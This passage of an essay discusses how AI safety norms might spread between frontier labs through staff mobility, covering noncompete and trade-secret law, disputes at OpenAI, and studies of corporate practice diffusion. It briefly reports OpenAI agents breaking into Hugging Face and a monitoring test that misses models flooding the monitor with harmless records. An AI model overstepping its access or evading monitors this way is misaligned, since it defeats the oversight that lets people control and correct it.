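Swapping staff would have raised the number of supporters at B from 60 to 70, and lowered it at A from 40 to 30, even if nobody had changed their mind. Only the other six supporters at B could be the result of persuasion, so the full increase would overstate how much the new recruits spread the norm. To identify those six, a researcher would have to survey the same people before and after the moves, including those who stayed put. Comparing B with a similar lab that hired nobody from A would also help, since opinion across the whole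 field might have shifted.

Surveys can show what employees believe, but not whether their lab acts on those beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest linking workers' past experience to their new employers' later patents, products and use of technology. A similar study of safety would compare dated records of each lab's tests and delayed launches with dated records of who joined and from where. The assessments that California now requires large developers to summarise could supply part of this data, although they won't show who argued for a test or tried to drop it.

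Involuntary departures would be especially informative. Wang and colleagues mention that Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025. People laid off this way didn't leave because of their views on safety, though they still have some choice about where to go next. If labs that happened to hire several of them began using Meta's tests soon afterwards, while similar labs did not, diffusion would be the more likely explanation.

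Comparing safety researchers with other staff leaving the same lab would also help. If both groups went to Anthropic at the same rate, its general appeal would be enough to explain the moves. If safety researchers went there much more often, sorting would be a more likely explanation, particularly if they kept choosing Anthropic when rivals offered similar pay and work.

To isolate the role of geography, researchers would need to compare people who moved between two San Francisco labs with people who moved from San Francisco to London, and see how often the new employer adopted a safety practice from the old one. If both kinds of move were equally likely to spread a practice, a cluster would help only by making job changes more frequent. If local moves were more likely to do so, perhaps because recruits could still ask former colleagues for help, being close would also make each move more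 effective.

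## What noncompete and secrecy law allow employees to carry

A researcher who leaves one San Francisco lab can start at another the following Monday. Someone who leaves Google DeepMind in London may have to wait a year, even if her new employer is a few streets away. Noncompete law governs how soon people can join a competitor, and California's is unusually permissive. Its secrecy law, which governs what they can disclose or use once they are there, is much closer to the law in other places.

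### California's ban on noncompetes

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. The rule dates from 1872, so it was not written with technology firms in mind.

Two laws strengthened California's ban on noncompetes from January 2024. AB 1076 added that section 16600 voids any noncompete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic's 2026 review of Californian trade-secret law, *USA*). AB 1076 also made it unlawful to include such a clause and required employers to tell staff who had signed one that it was void. SB 699 extended the ban to contracts signed outside California and let workers sue employers who try to enforce noncompetes.

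When it passed SB 699, the California Legislature found that California employers were still asking staff to sign noncompetes that no court in the state would enforce. A void clause can keep people in their jobs if they don't know it is void. The Legislature also complained that companies elsewhere were trying to stop California firms from hiring their former staff. It noted that California's courts already put the state's policy ahead of other states' laws when someone seeks a job in California. That should protect a researcher who arrives from Boston, but one who arrives from London is less safe, since an English court might still enforce an English contract against someone with money or a home in Britain.

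Nathan and colleagues describe a more recent California ban on "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers repay a debt or pay a penalty if they leave. The ban applies, with some exceptions, to contracts signed from 1 January 2026.

### Gilson's argument

In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that section 16600 made Silicon Valley's job-hopping possible. He thought the law had shaped the open culture that Saxenian had credited for the job-hopping. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, so an engineer on Route 128 who wanted to join a competitor might have to wait, change fields or move away. An engineer in California could join or start a competitor at once and take the know-how in her head with her.

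Firms probably wouldn't become this open on their own. Each wants to hire its rivals' engineers while keeping its own, so none has a reason to give up noncompetes first. A ban makes them all give up noncompetes together. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) cites a theoretical model in which firms left to themselves put too much effort into secrecy, which hurts innovation.

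A lab has little commercial reason to stop a researcher from taking a safety test to a competitor. It loses its advantage when a rival learns how it trains its models, but it may gain when a rival adopts a slow and expensive safety test, because both labs then bear the delay. But a noncompete restricts the researcher from joining the competitor at all, whatever knowledge they would bring, and a researcher who knows how a lab tests its models usually knows something about how it builds them.

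The freedom to leave also gives employees influence while they stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave together and follow him, and he returned within days. In *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California*, Vanham and Gordon (2023) argued that such a revolt would have failed at a leading French or Chinese company, where noncompetes could have kept the staff from joining a rival. OpenAI's employees overturned a decision by the board that supervised Altman, so the threat of leaving can weaken a check on a lab as well as support one.

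By 2026 some researchers were using the same leverage in favour of safety. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the most sought-after researchers had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

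OpenAI told Curi that it based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, and she noted that political pressure had also affected executives. Even so, a lab worries more about a resignation threat when the researcher can start work at a competitor the next week.

### London, China and the rest of the United States

Britain lets employers enforce a noncompete if it is reasonable. Google DeepMind used noncompetes to keep some staff from joining rivals for six months to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Some senior researchers reportedly faced a full year of garden leave, during which they were still paid but could not start another job. A former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone that far ahead.

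Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had gone to Microsoft, said staff wrote to him every week asking how to escape the restrictions. Some of them also asked him for a job, so he had a stake in the issue.

Google's AI researchers in the Bay Area can leave for OpenAI at once, while a colleague in London's King's Cross may have to wait a year to join OpenAI's office in the same district. London's labs are close enough for their staff to meet easily, but noncompete clauses slow the movement of staff between them, which is one of the main ways a cluster is supposed to spread know-how. TechRepublic reported that some British researchers were considering moving to California to avoid these restrictions.

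The British government proposed a three-month limit on noncompetes in 2023 but did not legislate. In November 2025 its successor published options for reform that ranged from limiting the length of noncompetes to banning them. The 2023 proposal would not have restricted paid notice periods or garden leave, so a similar reform might not help a DeepMind researcher whose contract keeps her on the payroll for a year.

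Vanham and Gordon note that noncompetes in China can last up to two years. They apply to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and the employer has to pay the former employee while the restriction lasts. Chinese law therefore allows a lab in Hangzhou or Beijing to restrain its frontier researchers.

The United States has no general federal ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission announced one in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The commission appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025, which leaves noncompetes mostly to state law.

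Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, allows noncompetes only for staff who earn above a threshold, and presumes that terms longer than 18 months are unreasonable. Well-paid AI researchers earn more than the threshold. But a law passed in 2026 will void almost all noncompetes in Washington from 30 June 2027, including existing ones, which will bring the state's rules much closer to California's.

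| Place | Can a lab keep a researcher from joining a rival? |
|---|---|
| California | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Washington State | Yes, if her pay is above a threshold; almost never from 30 June 2027 |
| Other American states | In most of them, if the terms are reasonable |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the terms are reasonable; reportedly six to twelve months at Google DeepMind |
| China | Yes, for up to two years, if the employer pays her |

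### Do noncompetes slow the movement of people and ideas?

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of Gilson's argument, using a monthly government household survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by 0.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the sample average. The rate was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause, such as California law.

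Outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. Section 16600 covers accountants and salespeople as well as engineers, so the law alone can't explain the job-hopping in the computer industry. It may matter only where employers are competing hard for the same people, as frontier labs are.

Michigan provided a better test because it changed its law apparently by accident. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but an antitrust reform in 1985 repealed the ban along with other statutes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. Michigan inventors' rate of changing jobs fell by about 8% relative to the others. The drop was larger among inventors with narrow technical specialities, which many AI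 safety researchers also have.

A later study by Marx and others (2015) found that more inventors left Michigan after the change, particularly for states that didn't enforce noncompetes. So noncompete law can affect where a cluster grows as well as how quickly people move within it. If DeepMind researchers go to California to escape garden leave, British contracts are adding to the concentration of AI talent in the Bay Area.

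Results from a single state can reflect other events there, such as the troubles in Michigan's car industry at the time. Johnson and colleagues therefore used law changes across the country. Their data include a score for how easily employers could enforce noncompetes in each state and the District of Columbia for every year from 1991 to 2014. Most changes came from precedent-setting court decisions, and the changes were spread fairly evenly across regions. They compared patenting before and after a state's first change with patenting elsewhere, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

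When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by the average amount, its citation-weighted patents fell by 16% to 18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the fall in patents reflects more secrecy rather than less innovation. A firm that is less worried about losing staff might keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, but patents also fell in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything, and companies did not report more valuable trade secrets. The most important patents fell at least as much as the rest.

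Other results connect the loss to people moving less. Inventors changed jobs less often where noncompetes became stricter, and patenting fell most in the fields of technology where mobility fell most. The effect was twice as large on patents that cited another American company's work as on patents that cited none, which is what one would expect if engineers were no longer bringing ideas from their old employers.

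Stricter laws appear to reduce invention overall rather than just move it to other states. Johnson and colleagues compared fields of technology, some of which were concentrated in states that became stricter. Their estimates imply that patenting in a typical field would fall by 23% if every state tightened its law by the average amount, compared with 18.4% in a single state that tightened its law alone. If the work had simply moved, the national loss would have been smaller than the local one.

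Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also studied changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduced innovation, with larger effects on the most novel patents and the most innovative firms. They think the likely cause is that less knowledge flows between firms, because a fall in the number of new firms can't explain the whole effect. Johnson and colleagues describe these estimates as quite similar in size to their own.

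Restricting job moves did the most harm to the most original inventions, which is some evidence against the worry that these moves make labs think alike. If people who change employers mainly spread their old employer's habits, restricting them should leave more variety. Recruits may instead help a firm combine ideas that nobody had put together before. The finding is less reassuring for AI safety, because a patent's novelty depends on how one invention differs from earlier ones, and labs could all produce novel models while sharing the same flawed assumptions about how to test them.

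### What critics of Gilson say

Some legal scholars reject both Gilson's history and the policy others have based on it. They point out that California's noncompete ban had important exceptions while Silicon Valley was overtaking Route 128. Firms there could also keep people and ideas in other ways, such as pay that depended on staying, or lawsuits over patents and trade secrets. Accounts of Route 128 in the 1970s and 1980s, meanwhile, describe many engineers changing jobs and founding companies. The critics think the switch from minicomputers to personal computers better explains the regions' fortunes, and add that the Boston area remained an important centre of innovation, especially in the life sciences.

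The critics also defended noncompetes in principle. An employer that teaches a worker general skills risks paying for a competitor's training, so it may teach less if she can leave at any time. They wanted courts to keep judging whether each noncompete was reasonable, and they considered the statistical studies available in 2020 too weak to justify a nationwide ban.

Johnson and colleagues addressed the objections to earlier studies, so their work is hard to dismiss on the same grounds. It covers every state law change over 24 years, distinguishes important patents from trivial ones, and checks whether inventions merely moved. The critics were partly right about investment, since listed companies invested more in research and other intangible assets when noncompetes became easier to enforce. But those companies still produced fewer patents, so the extra spending did not make up for the loss.

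The later studies don't confirm Gilson's historical account, because they cover changes to state laws made after 1991, when Silicon Valley had already pulled ahead. The job-hopping survey supports his claim about job movement within the computer industry, but it has no figures from the years when the two regions diverged. Massachusetts inventors also don't look unusually isolated in Kwon and colleagues' citation data.

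Noncompetes slow the movement of specialised people and hurt inventions that build on other firms' work. A lab under strict noncompete law therefore probably learns techniques from its competitors more slowly, including techniques for testing models. But none of these studies examined whether recruits persuaded their new employers to adopt costly precautions, so they can't show whether noncompetes protect or damage safety norms.

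### Trade-secret suits

Companies that can't stop employees from leaving can still sue over trade secrets they take. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law firm Procopio's *California’s Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation* argues that the ban pushes companies towards such suits, and states that California's courts see more of them than any other state's. The firm works on these cases, and California also has an unusually large technology industry, so the ban may explain only part of the difference.

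xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how much a company has to prove. It claimed in September 2025 that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. A federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claims in February 2026 but let xAI try again. One engineer had allegedly taken source code about a month before he started at OpenAI, but, as Nathan and colleagues explain, xAI didn't allege that he had used it there. The court said that possessing a secret is not enough. Otherwise an employer could face a claim whenever a recruit had, without its knowledge, improperly taken files from an old job.

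xAI revised its complaint and lost again. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misuse secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

Apple has had more success so far with its suit against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer. In July 2026 it accused them of extracting secrets from former Apple staff. The alleged secrets concern devices, including their design, manufacture, components and testing, and have nothing to do with AI safety. At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information (Claims Journal's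 *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets, calling it a "huge ask".

OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. It has also accused a former employee, who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back, of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found nothing to support this. OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

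Hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI by then, and the suit did not seek their return. Trade-secret law restricts what people do with information, so it limits job changes much less than a noncompete does. But it can make a new employer nervous. Procopio advises companies to have recruits confirm in writing that they won't bring or use confidential information, to block external storage devices, and to watch for unusual file transfers in their first months. A careful lab might also tell a new safety researcher not to describe her old employer's tests at all, even the parts she could lawfully share.

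### What OpenAI's staff may say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents forbade departing staff ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

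Terms like these, known as non-disparagement clauses, let people change jobs but limit what they can do to uphold a norm afterwards. Under the old documents, a researcher could have gone straight from OpenAI to Anthropic with her technical skills, but she would have risked a large part of her savings by saying that OpenAI's testing was careless. Norms rely on people objecting to breaches, so a ban on criticism may damage them more than a long wait between jobs would.

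By September 2026, OpenAI's staff were openly criticising the company. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but "very happy" that it allowed him to say so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). He lost his job less than three weeks later.

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July hack, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

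Forlini (2026) reports their accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, all three denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

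OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies, but it has not published the details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

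Outsiders can't tell which account is right. All three may have broken rules that any company would enforce, particularly one that holds information about dangerous models. But the effect on their former colleagues depends only partly on who is right. The letter said that current employees had become afraid to speak up. Without published reasons, they can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator broke the rules, so it is safest for them to have fewer.

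Balesni's case bears most directly on how practices spread between labs. ABC News, citing the letter, reports that he was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. If staff at other labs now hesitate to do similar work, a practice like the monitoring test will spread more slowly, even though everyone remains free to change jobs. The letter also expresses concern that OpenAI might end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access, which would make it harder for evaluators to carry good testing methods from one lab to another.

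### Which safety knowledge the rules hold back

The table applies the general rules to a safety researcher who moves between two California labs. A court could rule differently if her contract or the facts were unusual.

| What she knows | Can she share or use it at her new lab? |
|---|---|
| Published tests and safety policies | Yes |
| General skill, such as telling a safe model from a broken test setup | Yes |
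| Unpublished test questions, code and pass marks | Probably not |
| Unpublished evidence that a test misses a dangerous model | Probably not |
| That her old lab skipped a test before a launch | Often not, though the law protects some reports to officials |
| Her view that every lab ought to run the test | Yes |

Much of the know-how in Marshall's account is general skill, so a Californian lab can gain it by hiring. In London, DeepMind's garden leave could delay the transfer of even general skill. The difference between the two places is therefore largest for skills that nobody can write down.

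In both places, secrecy rules stop employees from sharing the details. Some of this secrecy helps safety, since test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, and a description of how a model evaded its monitor could help someone misuse it. But the usual American definition of a trade secret can also cover a lab's failures, because knowing what doesn't work is valuable if it saves a competitor from repeating the mistake. A researcher who knows that the monitoring test misses models that flood the monitor with harmless records may therefore need her old employer's permission to warn her new one, even if a group of labs shares this blind spot and needs the warning.

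A norm depends most on news that a lab skipped a test, because people can't disapprove of something they haven't heard about. Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, and SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic danger. Neither gives an employee a general right to tell friends at a neighbouring lab. If skipping the test broke no law and the danger fell short of catastrophic, she might have nobody outside the company she could safely tell. The embarrassment that the case for concentration relies on would then never arise unless someone broke confidence.

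Employees do break confidentiality rules, and living near each other may make this easier. The rules apply equally to an email to London and a dinner conversation in San Francisco, but the email leaves a record. If labs enforce secrecy more strictly, sensitive exchanges may shift towards private conversations between people who trust each other, which are easier to have in the same city. The information shared this way is likely to be vague, though. For example, hearing that a lab rushed a launch can damage people's opinion of that lab, but it doesn't help another lab improve its tests.

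Labs could remove part of this obstacle without a change in the law, because the owner of a secret can choose to share it. A lab could promise not to sue former employees for passing on safety tests, or let its staff warn named people at other labs about failed tests. It would lose less this way than by giving up its training methods, but someone would first have to decide which details are safe to release, and the dispute over Balesni's work suggests that a lab and its researchers may disagree about that.

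### Does a year of leave harm norms less than it delays secrets?

If technical secrets lose their value within months while people's convictions last for years, a year of garden leave at DeepMind would delay the transfer of capabilities more than it would weaken safety norms, though none of these studies tests this. The researcher would arrive at her new lab with outdated knowledge of how to train a model, but she would still believe that nobody should launch one untested.

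A calculation shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose a secret loses half its value every six months and a conviction loses half its strength every five years. After t months, the fraction left of either is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its half-life in months.

| | Left after six months | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Secret that halves every six months | 50% | 25% |
| Secret that halves every three years | 89% | 79% |
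| Conviction that halves every five years | 93% | 87% |

If secrets age quickly, a year of leave removes three-quarters of what the researcher could tell a rival about building models but only an eighth of her commitment to testing them. If secrets age slowly, the difference nearly disappears. The former DeepMind employee who called a year "forever" was talking about getting hired, so the remark is only indirect evidence of how fast knowledge goes out of date. The details of a particular model probably age quickly, but a good sense of which experiments are worth running could last much longer.

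Even if the numbers in the first row are about right, the inference applies to norms, not safety techniques. A monitoring test designed for last year's models may be as outdated as last year's training method, so leave would delay both kinds of know-how. It would also keep researchers out of every lab for a year, and although they would keep their convictions, they could not influence any launch during that time. In the earlier example, five researchers saved a safety test by moving to a lab with too few objectors. If they had to spend a year on leave first, that lab might release several models untested before they arrived.

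Leave may also deter people from moving at all. That could help DeepMind keep researchers who would object to a skipped test, but it would weaken their threat to resign over one. Johnson and colleagues cite Mueller (2022), who found that strict noncompetes make inventors more likely to switch industries. A safety researcher who did so would no longer be working at any lab.

The outcome also depends on whom DeepMind restrains. Google says it uses noncompetes selectively, and TechRepublic specifically mentions people on key projects such as the Gemini models. If safety researchers can usually join competitors sooner than the people who train models, garden leave would slow the spread of capabilities more than the spread of safety practices, which is a better result than the inference predicts. If DeepMind restrains safety researchers just as often because they know the same secrets, garden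 leave would delay both equally.

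## Which corporate practices spread between neighbouring firms

Because of secrecy rules, some of a lab's safety practices are public and only insiders see the rest. Hardly any research has directly examined which of these practices spread between neighbouring labs. Researchers who study corporate governance, meaning how boards direct and supervise companies, have examined the same question for other practices, some public and some secret. They tried to find out whom each company had copied.

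### Poison pills and golden parachutes

In the 1980s, many large American companies faced takeover bids their managers opposed, and their boards responded with the newly invented poison pill and golden parachute. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if an unwelcome buyer's stake passes a set limit, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

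In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve compared how poison pills and golden parachutes spread among large industrial companies. They estimated how much a company's chance of adopting each one rose when companies that shared a director with it had already done so, and when companies headquartered nearby had. Poison pills spread quickly through shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly among companies in the same area.

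Davis and Greve explained the difference by how visible each practice was and how legitimate it seemed. Companies announced their pills, and directors could defend them as a way to get shareholders a better price. Parachutes attracted less notice and looked more like executives enriching themselves. Directors who weren't sure whether parachutes were proper judged by what other local companies were doing.

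The adoption of golden parachutes varied a lot by city. Most companies in Dallas soon had them, while most or all of those in San Jose refused them, according to Marquis, Glynn and Davis (2005), in *Community Isomorphism and Corporate Social Action*. San Jose is in Silicon Valley, where boards may have shared a norm against golden parachutes, even though these would have enriched their own executives. They may also have had less reason to fear takeovers.

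Poison pills had many critics, particularly among shareholders, but most of the directors who voted on them thought they were acceptable. So a practice that outsiders dislike can spread quickly and openly if the people in charge find it acceptable.

### Why shared directors lost their influence

*Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) reports the results of an earlier study by Davis of poison pills, a defence against hostile takeovers. Sharing a director with one company that already had a pill raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60%. Three such links more than doubled the rate, and six raised it to about 2.5 times that of a company with none. The first link made the most difference, so evidently some boards adopted a pill without waiting for the second example that the strictest version of Centola and Macy's threshold model requires.

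A few people who sat on many boards created most of these links. A director links every pair of companies whose boards they sit on, so someone on two boards creates one link and someone on nine creates 36. Vernon Jordan sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s. In 1994 at least 75 people sat on five major American boards, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies.

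Chu and Davis examined the records of about 27,000 directors from 1997 to 2010 and found that boards had stopped favouring directors who already held several seats. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely to gain another as a director with one seat. By 2009 a director with three or more seats was only two-thirds as likely to gain another as a director with one. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, investors began to suspect that directors with many seats were too busy to pay attention. In 2004 an influential firm that advises investors on how to vote began opposing directors who sat on more than six boards. Fewer than ten people exceeded that limit, so the rule mattered mainly as a sign that opinion had changed.

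Work in Progress' *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?* (2017) also links the network's break-up to the scandals and the law that followed them. It adds that activist shareholders then won more of their campaigns because companies could no longer rely on their connections to resist them.

To test how the change would affect the spread of a practice, Chu and Davis simulated adoption of the poison pill on both the old and the new network. Within five years, 62% of companies adopted it on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 network. Among companies adopting the pill halfway through the simulation, two-thirds had links to at least three earlier adopters in the old network, compared with a quarter in the new one. The simulation assumed that each shared director was as influential as in the 1980s. It therefore estimates how far a practice could still spread through shared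 directors, but provides no evidence about how any real practice has spread since 2000. Shi (2025), by contrast, still describes directors who sit on several boards as helping information and strategies pass between companies.

Frontier labs could not have relied much on shared directors to spread practices, because American competition law generally bars anyone from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Two rival labs could usually be linked only through a third company, such as a bank whose board includes a director from each lab.

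### The dispute over backdated stock options

Stock-option backdating is a better guide to habits that labs keep secret, because companies hid it too. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board grants 10,000 options when the shares cost $50, but three weeks earlier they cost $40. If the company reports the earlier date as the grant date, the executive can buy at $40, which makes the options worth $100,000 more. The company also avoids recording that gain as an expense, because it appears to have granted the options at the market price. Companies could legally backdate options if they disclosed it and recorded the expense, but then they had nothing to gain from it.

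By late 2005, 29% of listed American companies had backdated stock options, according to an estimate quoted in *How Misconduct Spreads* (Mohliver, 2018). The public learned of the practice only in March 2006, when the Wall Street Journal exposed it. Companies could hardly have copied it from published documents, so researchers have tried to work out which private contacts spread it.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby found that a company was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that already did. The increase was about a third of the average probability, so if the average chance were 6%, such a director would add two percentage points. Sharing an auditor or a location with other backdating companies also helped explain which companies started.

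Audia and Yao disagree, finding in *The Spatial Diffusion of an Invisible Corporate Practice*, which covers 1981 to 2005, that backdating did not spread through shared directors. Companies were more likely to backdate if others nearby had done so, but only in places where local companies shared many directors. On this account, shared directors were a sign of a close local business elite whose members talked to each other, and any of them could have passed on the secret.

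Mohliver attributes the spread of backdating to the local offices of audit firms, which check companies' financial reports. An auditor in Dallas sees the confidential records of many Dallas companies and can tell one client how others handle a problem. To test this, Mohliver collected 56,761 option grants made at 5,616 companies before backdating was exposed, and flagged any grant dated on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. A month has about 21 trading days, so chance alone would put roughly 5% of grants on that day, but the actual share was 7.5%. Many of the flagged grants were therefore probably honest, but chance shouldn't make them more common among one auditor's clients than another's.

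For each grant, Mohliver calculated how common backdating had recently been among companies in the same city and among clients of the same local audit office. For each group, the table shows how many percentage points a company's chance of backdating would change if every company in the group backdated rather than none.

| Period | Other clients of the same audit office | Other companies in the city |
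|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to July 2002 | +4.2 | No clear effect |
| July 2002 to March 2006 | −3 (weak evidence) | +9.6 |
| March 2006 to December 2010 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The share of clients that backdated differed between audit offices by less than 100 percentage points. In the first period, a rise of 20 percentage points in an office's share would have raised another client's chance of backdating by less than one percentage point.

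Companies that wanted to backdate might also have sought out lenient auditors. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 made it possible to test this, because all its clients had to find new auditors. Mohliver followed 476 of them. Companies from Andersen offices with many backdating clients were more likely to backdate afterwards. This was mainly true of those that moved to an office with few such clients, which suggests that they took what they had learned with them.

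An audit firm's offices in other cities did not affect whether stock-option backdating spread among a local office's clients. The practice could spread among the clients of one Andersen office while it declined among the clients of another, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Auditors Helped Spread Stock-Option Backdating*. Mohliver told London Business School in an interview that auditors are usually hired, promoted and given clients within one office. He thought a practice that left no paper trail could spread only through "close-proximity untraceable networks".

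Dechow and Tan (2017), in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, suspect that backdating spread through the lawyers who help companies set up their stock plans. They identified backdating from companies that later had to correct their accounts, which avoids mistaking lucky timing for fraud but misses companies that were never caught. In 13,912 yearly records of companies that granted options, the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher if the company's law firm had another client that backdated. That held after accounting for shared directors and location. They found no sign that backdating was concentrated among the clients of particular large audit firms, but they compared whole firms, which would hide the differences between offices that Mohliver found.

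These explanations are hard to separate because two companies in the same city may share a director, an auditor and a lawyer, and their chief executives may be friends. Mohliver's main comparisons don't measure shared directors or law firms, so some of the effect he attributes to auditors may be due to those ties instead. The studies agree more about the kind of contact that spread the secret than about who made it. Companies learned it from people they already dealt with in confidence. Every study that tested for an effect of location found one, at least in some places or periods.

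### How the auditors changed sides

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the accounting scandals. The act required companies to report option grants within two days, which left little time to pick a favourable date, though it didn't mention backdating. Clients of an audit office with many backdaters had been more likely than other companies to backdate, but after the act they became less likely to. Mohliver concludes that the offices that had spread the practice began to eliminate it. His evidence for this reversal is marginal, and weaker than his evidence that auditors had spread backdating.

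Auditors had good reasons to turn against backdating before their clients did. They followed changes in the law as part of their job. An office could also see how many of its clients were backdating, and each one added to its risk of being caught. The act also removed a local office's incentive to go easy on a client's accounts in the hope of selling it other services. Mohliver describes an experiment in which 139 experienced auditors were about 30% more likely to approve ambiguous accounts when told that the company had hired them.

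Backdating went on spreading between neighbouring companies for almost four more years. An executive who realised it had become dangerous had no particular reason to warn friends at other companies. In Mohliver's data, neither neighbours nor auditors had a clear effect after the Wall Street Journal's report, which exposed the practice and made clear that it was illegal.

Mohliver also interviewed 17 managers and auditors who worked during those years. All of them knew colleagues who had benefited from backdating or recommended it, though none admitted being directly involved. They didn't remember it seeming clearly wrong at the time, and one senior audit executive said it was "pretty much standard practice" by 2002. People inside a cluster can apparently regard a hidden practice as normal while outsiders have never heard of it.

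### Exceptions to the pattern

Together, the studies suggest that companies rely on local contacts much more for practices that are secret or that they aren't sure are acceptable than for practices that are public and accepted. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2015), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found a similar local pattern in financial misconduct generally. Its rate varied between cities and was higher where politicians were more corrupt and where doctors more often did things that were legal but ethically questionable. Differences in how strictly authorities enforced financial law would not explain the doctors' behaviour, so the researchers think local norms are a better explanation.

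But some public and accepted practices also spread locally. *Neighborhood Matters*, a study of how location affects stock options for ordinary employees, quotes an executive at a Seattle retailer: "We give options to rank and file employees because Microsoft does". The retailer could have read about such plans anywhere, so it probably cared about Microsoft's because the two companies recruited from the same city. AI labs compete for staff even more directly, so a lab might copy a neighbour's public safety practice to avoid losing researchers who value it.

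Corporate giving is another exception, and like safety work, it involves spending company money for other people's benefit. Marquis and colleagues argue that companies look to their neighbours to decide how much to give and to what, because people disagree about whether companies should give at all. In Columbus, Ohio, the large companies they examined tended to support children's causes, while those in Cleveland put more into housing. They use the two cities, with only seven companies in each, to illustrate a theory. They also cite a study of 50 communities in which 77% of corporate giving stayed in the community it came from. Neighbours can see what that money does, but a safety test mostly benefits strangers, so local pressure to run one may be weaker.

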